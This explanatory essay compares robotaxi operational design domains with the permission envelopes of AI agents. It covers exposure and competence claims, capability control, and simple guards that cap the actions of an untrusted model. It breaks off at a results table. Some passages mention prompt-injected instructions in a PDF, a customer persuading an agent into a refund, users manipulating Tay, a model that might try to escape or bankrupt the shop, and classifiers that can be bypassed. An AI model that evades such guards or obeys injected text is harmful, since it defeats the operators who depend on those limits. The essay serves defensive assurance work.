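# Restricting where a general-purpose AI model acts without restricting what it can do

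## What does an operational design domain promise about a vehicle?

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and hours of the day, in which the makers of an automated driving system intend it to work. Robotaxi companies state an ODD for each service they run, and regulators write it into permits. Companies that use AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text) now set somewhat similar boundaries. An operator can limit which files an agent may read, which systems it may change and how much money it may spend, without changing what the model can do. People have only fairly recently begun to ask how much safety such a boundary provides. Vehicle engineers have worked on the same question for longer and have a clear account of what a boundary entitles them to claim, so it makes sense to start with cars.

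### The definition

The commonly used definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *J3016* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", including restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. *J3016* also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 3 system does all of the driving but needs a person ready to take over when it signals. A Level 4 system needs nobody, as long as it stays inside its ODD. A Level 5 system would have no ODD and could drive wherever a typically skilled person could. Robotaxis are Level 4 rather than Level 5 because they are limited to an ODD.

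An operational design domain might allow a robotaxi to drive on mapped city streets, at no more than 35 mph, when there is no snow. All the conditions have to hold at once, so a dry street one block off the map is outside the domain, and so is a mapped street under snow. Real domains set similar conditions. According to The Robot Report, an early California permit let Cruise carry passengers in certain parts of San Francisco between 10 PM and 6 AM, at up to 30 mph, including in light rain and fog. NHTSA, the US federal road-safety regulator, restricts Zoox's robotaxis to listed roads, with speed limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph in Clark County, Nevada. Waymo's domain in northern California is on file with the California Public Utilities Commission as a shaded map.

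The manufacturer sets these limits itself, and SAE notes that it may do so for business reasons as well as technical ones. SAE also states that J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgment of how well a system performs. A company could therefore publish an ODD for a car that drives terribly inside it and still be using the term correctly. A concept paper from ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development, instead describes the ODD as the environment in which a vehicle "can drive safely", which is probably what most people take the term to mean. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found J3016 still prevalent among drivers, manufacturers and policymakers, but also found a gap between the clarity it offers and what those groups understand. ASAM's stronger reading is the useful one for safety, but a manufacturer needs evidence to support it.

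### From a list of conditions to a claim

*Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, describes what that evidence must cover. Hawkins starts from the vehicle's weaknesses. For example, bright sunlight striking a camera at an angle may impair its view, and water or ice lengthens stopping distances. Engineers turn such limits into stated conditions. They then have to show that the vehicle drives safely while the conditions hold, detects when they stop holding, and then reaches a safe state. If they don't have enough evidence, they narrow the conditions and try again.

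Gaps in the list carry through to every later stage of the process. If nobody writes low sun into the robotaxi's domain, nobody may test for it, collect images of it or ask what would happen at a west-facing junction at six in the evening. Public taxonomies help, including an international standard for specifying an ODD, but Hawkins points out that none is guaranteed to be complete. A very long description becomes intractable, so he suggests starting coarse and adding detail where it turns out to affect the vehicle, for instance where a sensor proves sensitive to a particular kind of light.

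Engineers then look for hazards within the listed conditions, and a narrow domain gives them fewer to consider. For the robotaxi, they must consider a cyclist who swings out from behind a parked van and rare events that are still in scope, such as a police officer directing traffic, but they can leave out merging at 70 mph. SAE makes the same point with airport shuttles, which have run without drivers for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers, where little can go wrong.

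Then comes evidence from inside the domain: simulation, track tests, miles on real streets. In its proposed rules the California DMV (2025), the state's vehicle regulator, asked for 50,000 miles of driverless testing within the very domain where the company means to operate. One way to add the evidence up comes from Smart and Stetson (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment with Fully Quantified ODDs*, who treat the risk of a domain as a sum over the scenarios that make it up. For failures alone the sum would look like this:

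p = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + fₙqₙ

Here fᵢ is the share of trips in which scenario i occurs (counting one scenario per trip, for simplicity) and qᵢ is the chance that the vehicle fails in it. p therefore depends on the mix of trips. If the fleet moves from quiet weekday mornings to Saturday nights outside bars, p can rise even though every condition on the list still holds.

Some ODD limits are much harder for a vehicle to detect than others. J3016 says that Level 3 and Level 4 features monitor and enforce their own ODD limits. This is fairly simple at the edge of a map, where the vehicle compares its position with a stored boundary, but harder for weather and road surface. SAE also allows for brief changes that do not count as leaving the domain. For example, a system that needs visible lane lines may continue past a short faded stretch by using its digital map or following the car ahead, and ask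 for help only if the lines stay faded. Somebody therefore has to set a threshold, and the vehicle's sensors have to detect when conditions cross it. In May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis after a software defect led some of them to drive into flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). SAE lists flooded roads among the conditions in which even a Level 5 vehicle should stop and wait. Excluding flooded roads in a document would not have kept those cars out of the water, because the software still had to recognise the water and respond to it.

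The last step is to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3 the person in the car may have to achieve this condition, while a Level 4 system must be able to do so unaided. The joint international edition of the standard, iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, gives the example of a city robotaxi that has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons emergency assistance. Leaving the domain calls for the same kind of response. The right way to stop depends on the vehicle and the place. In *Minimal risk condition*, an entry from the British standards body BSI, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault drives to the hard shoulder, whereas a slow shuttle with a damaged forward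 sensor might stop where it is.

A minimal risk condition still carries some risk, since a car stopped in a live lane is a hazard. Under the joint standard, a vehicle may also drive outside its ODD for a while to reach its stopping place. If snow starts falling when the robotaxi is halfway across a long bridge, the safety argument has to cover driving the rest of the bridge in snow.

### What the claim covers

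Together, these steps support a claim that under conditions D, the probability of failure is at most p, or P(failure | D) ≤ p. For the robotaxi, D is the mapped streets, the speed cap and the absence of snow, and p might be one serious failure in a million trips (an invented figure).

The statement covers only driving inside D. Outside it, the vehicle may drive badly or perfectly well. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Waymo spent the winter before March 2026 running its cars through slushy streets in six places. In Philadelphia, the cars had a driver aboard and Waymo offered no driverless service. Those cars may have handled the snow without trouble, but nobody is entitled to rely on that until Waymo has gathered the evidence and enlarged the domain.

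Suppose that in a share u of trips the robotaxi drives on outside D without noticing. The claim about D does not limit the failure rate on those trips, so the best bound for all trips is roughly p + u. If p is one in a million and u is one in a thousand, that bound is about one in a thousand, a thousand times weaker than the claim about D. The true rate may be far lower, but the evidence does not show it. The safety argument therefore needs to include detection and the safe stop. Without them, even a superb record within D is little evidence of how safe the vehicle is in actual use.

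A claim about D can also be wrong within D. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 after incidents that included three of them driving into a construction zone.

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, raise the more basic worry that a neural network may divide up the world quite differently from the people who define D. People describe D in terms such as fog, lane markings and pedestrians, while the network works on arrays of numbers. In their example, an image-recognition system labelled street art on a building as a bus, although no listed weather or road condition had changed. They would rather put effort into working out the domain the network has learned, though they are unsure how feasible this is. Their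 short position paper does not measure how often such mismatches cause harm, but it gives a reason not to trust a list of conditions as the only guide to testing.

### Assurance and the safety case

Engineers call the work of justifying such a claim "assurance." In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe an assured system as one that people have good reason to believe will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so no more often than a stated, very low rate, such as once in a million demands (occasions on which the system has to do its job). They distinguish this sharply from making a system more reliable. Halving a car's crash rate is worthwhile, but the car is not assured unless its developers can also justify an upper limit on the rate that remains.

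Testing alone can rarely show that a vehicle meets a strict limit on failures. If the limit is one serious failure per million miles, a car that fails ten times too often, once every 100,000 miles on average, would still have about a 61 percent chance of covering California's 50,000 miles without a serious failure. For their most critical systems, engineers have traditionally supplemented testing with a near-complete understanding of how they work inside. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible at present for systems that learn from data, because their inner workings are too opaque.

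The argument is set out in a document called a safety case. Ryan and McDermid give the usual definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The ODD defines that environment. In the robotaxi's safety case, the main claim might be the sentence about D and p. Supporting claims, such as that the sensors detect snow early enough and that the car can always reach a safe stopping place, would each be backed by test results or analysis that a critic can check. California's updated rules require manufacturers to prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations, according to Automotive Fleet. The 2025 proposal would also have required manufacturers to certify that they designed their vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside the disclosed domain.

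### General-purpose models and agents

A robotaxi's software exists to drive, but a general-purpose model has no single job. The most familiar examples are large language models. To make one, developers train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions. The same network can afterwards translate a contract, find a bug in a program or explain a tax form, depending on the text it receives, although nobody built it separately for any of these tasks.

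On its own, such a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer runs it in a loop with tools, which are functions that other software provides, such as opening a file, searching the web, sending an email or running a program. The model writes a request in an agreed format. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next, and the loop repeats until the work is done or something stops it. A permission is a rule about which requests the software carries out. An insurer might let its agent read claim files but not change them, and approve payments only up to $200. The software around the model, or the system that holds the files, can enforce these rules whatever the model writes.

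Training a large model costs far more than running another copy of it, so developers train one model and sell its use to many customers. Each use by one operator, with its own instructions, tools, data and users, is a deployment. The model that sorts the insurer's claims may at the same moment be tutoring a schoolchild in chemistry and rewriting a bank's payment software, and the insurer's copy could still write payment software even though it is given only claims. The insurer's limits on what its agent may read and do, how often, for how long and at what cost make up an operating envelope. This envelope plays the role for the agent that the ODD plays for the robotaxi, though a $200 cap on payments does not show that the agent approves the right claims.

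## What does an operating envelope limit when the model inside is general-purpose?

The robotaxi's list of roads and the insurer's $200 cap are both boundaries, but they support different claims. The robotaxi company claims that its car drives well on the listed roads. The insurer can claim only that a bad payment will cost it no more than $200. That claim is easy to establish because it doesn't require testing the model's judgment, but it leaves out a lot, including how often the model makes bad payments.

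### Competence and exposure

A competence claim bounds how often a system fails at its task under stated conditions, as P(failure | D) ≤ p does for the robotaxi. For an agent, D describes the inputs it receives, such as the claims customers send to the insurer.

An exposure claim limits the damage instead. If E is the set of actions that the operating envelope permits, the claim is:

loss(a) ≤ L, for every action a in E

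The exposure claim includes no probability and holds whether or not the action was right. If the insurer's agent misreads a date, approves a forged receipt or obeys instructions that a fraudster hid in a PDF, the payment is still at most $200.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. A competence claim limits the frequency, p, and an exposure claim limits the severity, L. Neither can be worked out from the other. Suppose the agent decides 500 claims a day. With the cap alone, the worst possible day costs the insurer $100,000. If the insurer also had good evidence that the agent wrongly approves at most 1 percent of claims, the expected loss would be at most $1,000 a day. An agent with no cap might err only once in 10,000 claims and still send a million dollars to one customer.

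The two claims also need different evidence. To estimate p, the insurer has to run the agent on a fair sample of claims and know the right decision for each one. To establish L, it has to check that the payment system rejects anything above $200, which it can do without running the model. If the insurer switches to a different model, it has to estimate p again, but the cap works as before unless the new model bypasses it. The estimate of p describes the ordinary mix of claims, whereas a fraudster will look for the claims most likely to fool the agent, and the cap applies to those too.

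A stated exposure limit covers only the losses that somebody thought to count. The $200 limit applies to what the insurer pays out, but the agent may also refuse claims, and a customer it wrongly refuses could lose much more than $200.

### A medical-advice assistant

Suppose a clinic builds a medical-advice assistant on a general-purpose model, and patients type in their symptoms. The assistant can read the record of the patient it is talking to, but it cannot open other patients' records or edit any record. It can hold one appointment slot per patient per day, but it cannot prescribe. The clinic's ordinary software enforces these limits, whatever text the model produces.

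The clinic can now make some strong exposure claims. The assistant will not order the wrong drug, corrupt a record or show one patient another patient's test results, and it can waste at most one appointment per patient per day. An engineer could confirm each claim by examining the software, without asking the model any medical questions.

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells the clinic's assistant that his chest has felt tight since breakfast, and it recommends an antacid. The assistant has stayed inside its operating envelope. The clinic can't learn from the envelope whether this will happen once in ten such conversations or once in a million. Every exposure claim in the last paragraph would still be true if the clinic replaced the model with a much worse one.

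The example also shows where exposure claims stop being useful. The assistant is allowed to send messages, and the worst message could lead to a patient's death, so any limit on loss that covers the advice has to include that death. Software can tightly limit harm done through things it can count, such as money, files and bookings, but it has much less control over harm that depends on what a person believes after reading a paragraph. The clinic could restrict the assistant to questions about parking and opening hours, so that the worst message would cause a wasted trip, but then it would no longer be a medical-advice assistant.

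So the clinic needs a competence claim for the advice, and the narrowness of the task is not enough to support one. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. Transcription is a very narrow task, yet Whisper can insert phrases that nobody spoke, which in medical records can produce a wrong list of prescribed drugs. They also cite a procedure in which a language model extracts figures from materials-science papers and repeatedly checks its own work. Its precision was around 90 percent, so roughly one extracted figure in ten was wrong. Newer models may well do better, but someone has to test them on the task in question.

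Limiting the sources a model works from can still improve its answers. If the clinic's software gives the model approved medical leaflets and tells it to answer from those, the model has less opportunity to add something false from its training data. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to reduce errors, though the model may still misread a leaflet, and the software may fetch the wrong one. They think statistically valid testing could justify modest confidence in some applications where a failure does not threaten lives, but that the usual ways of benchmarking AI systems do not meet that standard. An envelope can therefore help make a competence claim true, but the clinic still has to gather the evidence for it.

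### Boxing and stunting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a closely related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. He described two families of methods for keeping such a machine from doing harm. One is capability control, which limits what the machine can do. (The other, motivation selection, shapes what it wants.) *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists several methods of capability control, including boxing, which minimizes the AI's interaction with the outside world, and stunting, which limits the AI's own abilities.

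Calling both boxing and stunting "capability control" is a little confusing. A summary of Bostrom from IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of emerging technologies, describes capability control as an attempt to limit an advanced AI's abilities. That fits stunting well, but a boxed system may be as capable as before, with fewer ways to act on the world.

An operating envelope is mostly boxing. The clinic has removed the assistant's access to the prescribing system but left the model's knowledge of pharmacology intact. Limits on what the assistant can read are harder to classify, because Bostrom counts restricting an AI's information as a form of stunting. An assistant that cannot see a patient's blood results is less able to advise that patient. However, a general-purpose model has extensive knowledge from its training, and withholding a few files removes none of it. Bostrom also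 warned that a strong AI might infer a great deal from very little information.

Boxing and stunting both trade safety against usefulness. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a boxed AI has to interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate. The clinic had the same problem with its messages. Stunting is hard because a developer must weaken the system enough to make it safe without making it useless. Whether developers can remove particular abilities from a language model is a separate technical question.

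Bostrom was considering a machine that might be trying to escape, whereas the clinic mostly worries about mistakes. The exposure claim has the same form in both cases because it doesn't depend on why the model chose a harmful action. The cases differ in how hard a person or the model will try to get past the software that enforces the limits.

### One application at a time

The engineer Heidy Khlaaf extended the term "operational design domain" from vehicles to general-purpose models. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) observed that most audits of AI systems examined their general properties without specifying where people would use them. She argued that this had made risk assessment "intractable" for models that can do almost anything, because they had too many applications, each with its own risks. She proposed that assessors first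 define an operational envelope, then assess the risks of each intended use separately. A hazard that appears in several applications still needs to be assessed again in each, since its causes and consequences may differ.

Khlaaf draws an analogy with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and nobody has a procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. She considers it unproductive to insist that assessors first work out how to evaluate a general model for all conceivable tasks. On this view, a person could assess the clinic's assistant but not the model inside it considered apart from any use.

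Khlaaf describes an envelope with five categories:

- the application (she lists 17 sample areas, from conservation to defence)
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the system uses
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as its training data or its interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability
- the assets at stake, such as data, money and equipment

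Assessors go through the combinations and record the hazards they find. In one of her examples, the application is human health and the hazard is a skin-cancer classifier whose training images under-represent some groups. The classifier is more likely to miss a cancer when the user has a non-white skin tone. Assessors then score each hazard by severity and probability, propose measures to reduce it, score it again, and repeat the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

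Khlaaf's categories would help the clinic with both kinds of claim. The application and users partly describe D. The list of assets shows which losses an exposure claim should limit, and the vectors suggest where those losses could come from. But the categories only describe a deployment, so the clinic still has to build the software that keeps the assistant out of the prescribing system.

They don't supply p either. Khlaaf leaves the likelihood of a hazard outside the scope of her paper and calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. This weakens the aviation analogy somewhat, since an inspector can learn a great deal about an aircraft from its design, whereas a language model's design reveals little about how it will answer a man with a tight chest. Assessing one application at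 a time makes the problem more manageable, but the probability of failure, the hardest number to estimate, is still missing.

In discussing what should count as a failure, Khlaaf also distinguishes system requirements, which state what a system is for, from safety requirements, which state what harm it must not cause along the way. A system requirement for a self-driving car might be to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement forbids changing lanes if that would make other drivers brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit. A car could meet the first requirement on every trip and regularly violate the second. The clinic's assistant might likewise answer 99 percent of questions correctly, with most of its errors falling on possible heart attacks. If the clinic defines failure as an average error rate, its competence claim may be true even if the assistant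 is unsafe.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who study critical systems, similarly argue that people can foresee the hazards of a system with a specific function by looking at the function and its surroundings, but for a general-purpose model they would have to consider everything anybody might ask of it. They suggest imagining a careless or malicious person doing the same job. A clinic already knows how a careless triage nurse can hurt people, and can use the error rate of competent nurses to help decide what rate to tolerate from a model. The method would have been useful to Microsoft, whose chatbot Tay was supposed to learn from its conversations on Twitter. In less than a day, malicious users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

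People sometimes miss hazards they could have foreseen. Bloomfield and Rushby report that a team led by Jatho applied a systematic hazard analysis to two AI systems, one for monitoring prescription drugs and one for face recognition in criminal justice. In both, the team found previously unrecognised hazards, which came from the people and institutions around the software as well as the software. The clinic might also miss hazards if it studied only the conversations and ignored, for example, patients who stop telephoning because they have an assistant.

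A specific function has another advantage, which Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate with a system for medical advice. Such a system doesn't need to query its language model about how to make a chemical weapon or hack into software, so its designers should make it unable to. The model may still contain this information, but patients cannot get it through the clinic, which removes a class of risk from this one deployment.

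Blocking dangerous questions without blocking medical ones is probably harder than it sounds. Someone who asks about the symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning could be a farm worker frightened after handling pesticides. A clinic can block access to its prescribing system with a simple rule, but it may need a second AI model to tell medical questions from dangerous ones, and that model will also make mistakes.

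### Is the contrast only one of degree?

This may exaggerate the difference between cars and agents. Driving software also has skills that extend beyond its operational design domain, since a car that drives well in rain can still steer when it starts to snow. And the domain limits exposure as well as supporting a claim about competence. A car at 25 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph, so a low speed limit reduces the damage from a crash even when the software is entirely at fault. Bloomfield and Rushby write that limiting the circumstances in which a vehicle operates lowers its assurance goals.

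The objection is mostly right. Either boundary can support either kind of claim, so it is better to label the claims than the machines. For example, an insurer that tested its agent properly on a fair sample of real insurance claims would have a competence claim much like a robotaxi company's.

Driving software and language models still differ greatly in degree, though. Driving software can steer, accelerate and brake. Outside its domain it may kill someone, but it will not send emails or transfer money. The vehicle sets much of the limit on what the software can do. For a language model, that limit depends almost entirely on the tools the operator connects, which might be only a chat window in one deployment and a company's payment system in another.

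People worry about a robotaxi leaving its domain because it may drive badly there, whereas a general-purpose agent that leaves its envelope may be very good at something harmful. The model inside the clinic's assistant might be excellent at finding security holes in the clinic's own software, and giving it a narrow job doesn't reduce that ability.

The vehicle engineers in the previous section narrow the domain until their evidence covers it, so the boundary reflects what they have learned about the car. An operator can write an agent's permissions in an afternoon, before gathering such evidence, by asking what the job requires and what losses would be acceptable. That can be a sensible way to limit exposure, but it becomes misleading if someone later reads the permissions as a list of things the agent does well.

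### One model with two boundaries

Two products from the AI company Anthropic show that access to a model can change without changing its abilities. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have "identical model weights" (the numbers a network learns in training), according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic did the same in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which also shared one underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.

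The difference lies in the safeguards around the model. For cybersecurity, a small detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything that looks relevant. A second language model then helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles blocked requests in place of Fable 5.1. The safeguards fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on them.

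The model itself is far more capable than that suggests. In Anthropic's tests with the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.8 of the 16 stages in ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Someone who tested only Fable 5.1 would judge the product correctly but badly underestimate the model. Anthropic considers the results without safeguards more relevant to its own risk assessment.

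In Bostrom's terms this is boxing, although the box restricts subjects as well as actions. It hinders some ordinary work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. Anthropic notes that safeguard interventions probably lowered Fable's results. The company can move the boundary without retraining the model. It now lets Fable 5.1 search source code for security flaws but still redirects requests to write attacks that use them.

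This boundary is less definite than a payment cap, which rejects every payment over the limit if the software works. Anthropic's safeguards have to judge what a request is about, so they can miss dangerous requests or fire on harmless ones. The company says its cyber safeguards are extremely difficult, but not impossible, to get around. Its biology safeguards used to fire too readily, and it says the current ones fire 85 percent less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology than those it launched with Fable 5. The exposure claim about Fable 5.1 therefore depends on a competence claim that the classifiers rarely miss a dangerous request, and a separate guard of this kind needs its own evidence.

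The arrangement would matter to the clinic if it built its assistant on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it still sends questions related to life sciences research and development to its Opus models, so an Opus model might conceivably answer a patient who asks about an experimental drug. The clinic's failure rate would then have to cover answers from both models.

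## How can limits on action support a safety claim about an untrusted model?

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to handle refund requests but doesn't know how often the model will get them wrong. The model may misread a receipt, or a customer may persuade it to refund a coat they never returned. The shop can still work out the most it could lose in refunds by treating the model as untrusted. This means the shop assumes nothing about the model's judgment or motives and argues entirely from the limits on the model's actions.

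### The refund agent

The argument starts with a list of every action the agent can take. It can look up an order, issue a refund of up to $100 and send a customer a message. The shop's payment service accepts at most 50 refunds a day from the agent.

The shop then works out the most each action could cost. A refund could cost at most $100, if it went to someone who was owed nothing. Looking up an order costs nothing by itself.

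Combinations come next, because actions that are harmless alone can do damage together. Four refunds of $100 get round a rule meant to stop a refund of $400. Reading an order is harmless, and so is sending a message, but an agent that reads one customer's address and sends it to another has leaked it. So the exposure claim has to cover sequences of actions as well as single ones:

loss(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ) ≤ L, for every sequence of actions that the envelope permits

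For money paid out in refunds, the worst sequence in a day is 50 refunds of $100, which comes to $5,000.

The shop still has to show that the limits hold whatever the model writes. A check inside the payment service counts as evidence if it rejects any refund that is over $100 or that would exceed the agent's daily number of refunds. An instruction in the prompt to stay under $100 doesn't count, because it works only if the model obeys it. The agent must also have no other way to reach money, such as gift cards, a colleague's password or the payment service's settings.

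If all this holds, the shop can conclude that it will lose at most $5,000 a day in refunds, even if the model is trying to bankrupt it. Testing the model could never support a claim that strong, because a test only shows how the model behaves during the test.

The wording of the limit affects how much the shop can lose. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can make 50 refunds at 11:59 PM and 50 more two minutes later, for a total of $10,000. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent and each has its own count, it can lose $50,000 a day. If nobody looks at the accounts for 30 days, even one copy can pay out $150,000. The shop should therefore work out how much it could lose before somebody notices and steps in.

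### What the $5,000 leaves out

Like the insurer's agent, the refund agent could refuse valid claims, and a cap on payments doesn't prevent that. The cap slightly worsens the problem, because the 51st customer with a valid claim has to wait until the next day.

The agent could also make promises. If it tells a customer that the shop will refund a $900 order and pay for a ruined holiday, no money has moved, so the payment service has nothing to reject, but the shop may still have to honour the promise. Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled, a case that Hong, She and colleagues (2026) cite in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a study of rules for AI agents.

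The agent could also disclose customers' data by looking up orders and putting what it finds into messages. The shop can limit this risk with software that lets the agent open only the logged-in customer's orders, so that it has no other customer's address to disclose. Refusals and promises are harder to limit this way, because they are ordinary text that the agent has to be able to write.

The shop can therefore claim that it will pay out at most $5,000 a day in refunds, but not that the agent can cost it at most $5,000 a day overall.

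### Two premises

Everything rests on two premises: that the enforcement works, and that the list of consequences is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence in an argument as a subjective probability, and the same approach gives a rough bound here:

P(the limit fails) ≤ P(the enforcement is flawed) + P(the list is incomplete)

If the shop puts these at 1 percent and 5 percent, it should allow for up to a 6 percent chance that the $5,000 figure is wrong. The formula does not include the model's error rate, although a more capable model may be more likely to find an existing flaw.

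The shop can gather good evidence about whether the limit is enforced. The check in the payment service might be a few dozen lines of code, so an engineer can read all of it and try a refund of $100.01, a negative refund, a refund in another currency and two refunds that arrive at the same instant. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the general practice of keeping a system's critical parts small and isolated from everything else, so that the most demanding checks apply to very little code. They add that a protective measure brings its own hazards, as when a fire-suppression system fails. The shop needs to know, for instance, whether all refunds would be blocked or allowed if the refund counter crashed.

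Showing that the list of consequences is complete is much harder. Bloomfield and Rushby write that hazard analysis is "not an exact science", and that even its best methods can miss things. Many serious failures occur when parts that each work as specified interact unexpectedly. Suppose the shop's marketing software sends a $30 voucher to anyone who has just received a refund. The refund agent, the payment service and the marketing software all work as designed, but the worst day now costs the shop $6,500.

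Designers also tend to define the system too narrowly, leaving out the people and institutions around it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI to make this worse, because software that can hold a conversation becomes more involved in people's affairs than its designers may realise. For example, an engineer who studies only the payment service would not find out about the promised holiday money.

### Letting a simple guard carry the claim

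The refund cap is an example of what Bloomfield and Rushby call the "dependability" perspective, which aims to trust the AI as little as possible. A simpler component, the guard, checks the AI's actions and can block or override them, and the safety claim depends on the guard. The alternative, which they call the "trustworthiness" perspective, seeks assurance in the AI itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Real systems fall between the two, depending on how much their safety cases rely on the AI's own good behaviour.

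Engineers used this idea before language models existed, when they had to put purchased software into critical systems without knowing how it had been developed. They called such software SOUP, for "software of uncertain pedigree."

How well a guard supports a safety claim depends on what it has to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-piloted unmanned aircraft that counts as safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. Neither uses AI, so engineers can assure both by established methods, and the safety claim for the whole aircraft can be very strong. Similarly, the refund cap needs only the amount and the count, which the payment service already holds.

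Guarding a self-driving car is harder, because the guard needs the locations of pedestrians. If it gets them from the same AI perception system as the driving software, it will miss any pedestrian that system misses. Even if engineers proved that the guard never lets the car hit a pedestrian who has been detected, the car could still hit one who hasn't. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path.

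Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider a guard that relies on AI perception "weakly assured at best". They take weak assurance to mean roughly one failure in a thousand demands, modest assurance one in a million, and strong assurance one in a billion, though they call these figures speculative.

If the shop wanted a guard to judge whether a refund was deserved or to watch for rash promises, it would have the same problem the clinic had with dangerous questions. It would probably need a second language model to read the complaint, look at a photo of the torn sleeve or understand the agent's messages.

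Adding a second model improves safety less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand only once in 100 million. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that there is no feasible way to confirm such independence, and no strong reason to believe in it, since some situations are hard for every system. A forged receipt good enough to fool the shop's agent has a fair chance of fooling the model that checks it.

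A weakly assured guard can still be useful alongside a strong one. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system makes shutdowns rarer, which is useful because they are disruptive and expensive. Likewise, the shop could put an AI fraud checker in front of the payment service and expect to lose much less on an ordinary day. But even if the checker catches 95 percent of fraud in tests, the shop's maximum loss is still $5,000, not $250, because the maximum has to cover a day when the checker catches nothing.

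Sometimes the operator can change the job so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track, so that it no longer needs sophisticated perception. Similarly, the shop could allow refunds only on orders that the warehouse has scanned back in. The guard can then check a database to see whether the coat came back. If the scanning is reliable, the shop can claim that it won't refund goods it never received.

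Simple guards also tend to cover only part of the danger, so a safety claim can rely on a guard only for the hazards it can detect and stop. For example, automatic emergency braking can prevent some forward collisions, but a US study sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories.

### How many rules can simple guards enforce?

In April 2026, Hong and colleagues examined this question for AI agents by studying symbolic guardrails, which use ordinary program code to enforce fixed rules, such as refusing to cancel a ticket unless it belongs to the customer who asked. They contrast these with neural guardrails, which use another AI model to judge whether an action looks safe.

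A review of 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety and security of agents found that 61 percent gave the agent no safety or security rules. Another 24 percent gave only goals too vague to write a guard for, such as not doing anything "unsafe." Only seven benchmarks had rules precise enough to check. Five of these stated rules for an agent as a whole, and all five concerned agents with a specific job. This supports the view that a narrow deployment makes it easier to say what must not happen.

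The researchers then checked whether ordinary code could enforce each rule in three sets of rules, for an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 42 of the 51 rules for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant, or 74 percent overall. Of the enforceable rules, 95 percent needed only simple measures, such as checking the details of a request, requiring the user to confirm it or sending a prewritten reply.

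The rules that code could not enforce were of four kinds:

- rules about tone and manner, such as staying neutral
- rules against making things up
- rules about following a procedure in order
- rules that call for common sense

One airline rule barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, so somebody has to judge what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder substitute that code can enforce, which is to block the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation." The agent could still promise compensation in a message, as the refund agent could.

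Finally, the agents ran with and without guardrails. The model had the full rules in its instructions in both conditions. The table counts only violations of rules that code can enforce.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, guardrails |
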